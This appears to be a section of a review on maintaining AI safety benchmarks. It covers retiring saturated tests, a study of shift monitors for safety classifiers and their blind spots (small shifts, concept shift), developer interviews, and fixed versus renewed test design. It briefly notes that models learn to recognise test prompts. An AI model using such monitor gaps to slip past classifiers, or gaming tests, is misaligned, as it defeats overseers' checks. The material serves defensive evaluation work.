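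Akhtar and colleagues advise developers to set the criteria while designing the benchmark. This also prevents a company from dropping a test only after its new model does badly. For example, a developer could decide in advance to stop publishing rankings once the top five models are statistically indistinguishable in two successive rounds. The exact limits would still require judgment, because the saturation index depends heavily on the assumed sample size.

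Evaluators of general abilities already retire tests openly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the tests in the company's index of model capabilities and separately lists "legacy evaluations", which include the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro and older versions of tests still in use. A similar list for safety benchmarks would show readers which tests are out of date while keeping the record of past scores.

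### Detecting a change in incoming data

Statistical monitoring can tell developers when to check whether a test still resembles real use. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied a monitor that needs no new labels. A safety classifier gives each incoming text a score for how likely it is to be unsafe. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

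D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no change in them, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

The main experiment used four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful requests and a mixture of languages. In each run, the classifier received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted 694 runs (86.8%) as valid detections and excluded the rest because the alarm came too early or a matching stream without any change also triggered one.

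With the 100-score window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. For paraphrased requests, the delay was 28 prompts with a fine-tuned DeBERTa model and 86 with ShieldGemma. False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams.

These results come from a much easier task than detecting gradual change in toxic language. The reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so the monitor may have responded to the rise in harmful prompts rather than to their wording. In the "temporal" condition, Leong inserted known jailbreak prompts at a chosen point instead of comparing texts from different years.

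Smaller changes are harder to detect. In a simulation with a constant share of changed prompts, the 100-score monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when changed prompts made up 20% of the traffic. A new insult in 1% of posts would probably go unnoticed. Harmless variety can also raise false alarms. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and other ordinary prompts, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

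An alarm also doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate, as Leong acknowledges. Concept shift can cause errors without triggering an alarm. When Meta changed its hate speech rules in January 2025, a classifier trained on the old rules would have given the same posts the same scores as before. The monitor would have raised no alarm, even though some of the classifier's decisions were now wrong under the new rules.

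Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers' decision thresholds automatically by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the program measured such a large difference between the old and new texts that it gave every old example the same minimum weight, so the adjustment had almost no effect. People still have to label a sample of recent texts after an alarm, and at regular intervals to catch changes that raise no alarm.

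### Why developers leave their benchmarks unchanged

Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to do so.

The developers knew that harms change. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and another said that online communities keep finding new ways around safeguards. But they worried more about saturation and leaked test items, which they encountered more often than changes in meaning.

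Lack of time, money and recognition discouraged developers from maintaining their benchmarks. One developer had planned to improve his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another said that updates would require new data, which was hard to obtain in mental health. Companies can get new examples more easily from their user logs and feedback, which helps explain why the developers in industry relied on internal tests.

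The interviews are useful for identifying obstacles but can't show how common they are. Li and colleagues recruited the five developers through professional contacts and social media, not at random, and four of them worked in industry at the time. Even in a random sample, finding that one developer out of five updates their benchmarks regularly would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. The results also rely on the developers' own accounts of their work, and Li and colleagues warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent.

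### Fixed and renewed tests

Fixed public tests are useful because anyone can repeat them. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models on the same five safety benchmarks because companies had mostly reported results on different ones. They cite a finding that evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks by March 2024. They also point out that outsiders can't confirm the results of private tests, even when an independent organisation runs them.

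A fixed test also allows comparisons that nobody planned. A researcher can run a new model on prompts from 2020 and compare its outputs with stored outputs from that year, as long as the same grader can score both sets. These comparisons become impossible if developers change the test every few months and discard the old versions.

Critics of fixed tests can answer that a precise comparison has little value if the test measures the wrong thing. Two successive models scored perfectly on OpenAI's extremism test while violations in real use rose almost sixfold. Developers who update a test could add the new kinds of failure and replace prompts that models have learned to recognise.

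Updating a benchmark makes it dependent on whoever maintains it. MLCommons relies on sponsors and volunteers and asks for further funding. Its working group includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, but their companies have an interest in how their own models score. Published rules for changing the benchmark would make undue influence easier to spot.

Automation makes updating a benchmark less work, but it also makes the results depend on the model used. GPT-5.4-mini both writes the prompts for AIR-BENCH Live and grades the answers, so replacing it would change the prompts and the grading at once. To separate the two effects, evaluators would have to score answers to the old prompts with both the old and new graders, then use one grader to score answers to the old and new prompts.

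Toxicity benchmarks work best with a fixed core of prompts and a regularly renewed part, each scored separately. The core shows whether models have changed on familiar abuse, while the renewed part shows how they handle current abuse. This takes more work than either kind of test alone, because someone has to maintain the prompts, keep the old grader running and repeat the bridging study with every release. A small team that can't do all of this can still publish the date, the retired prompts and every model output, so that others can run the bridging study later.
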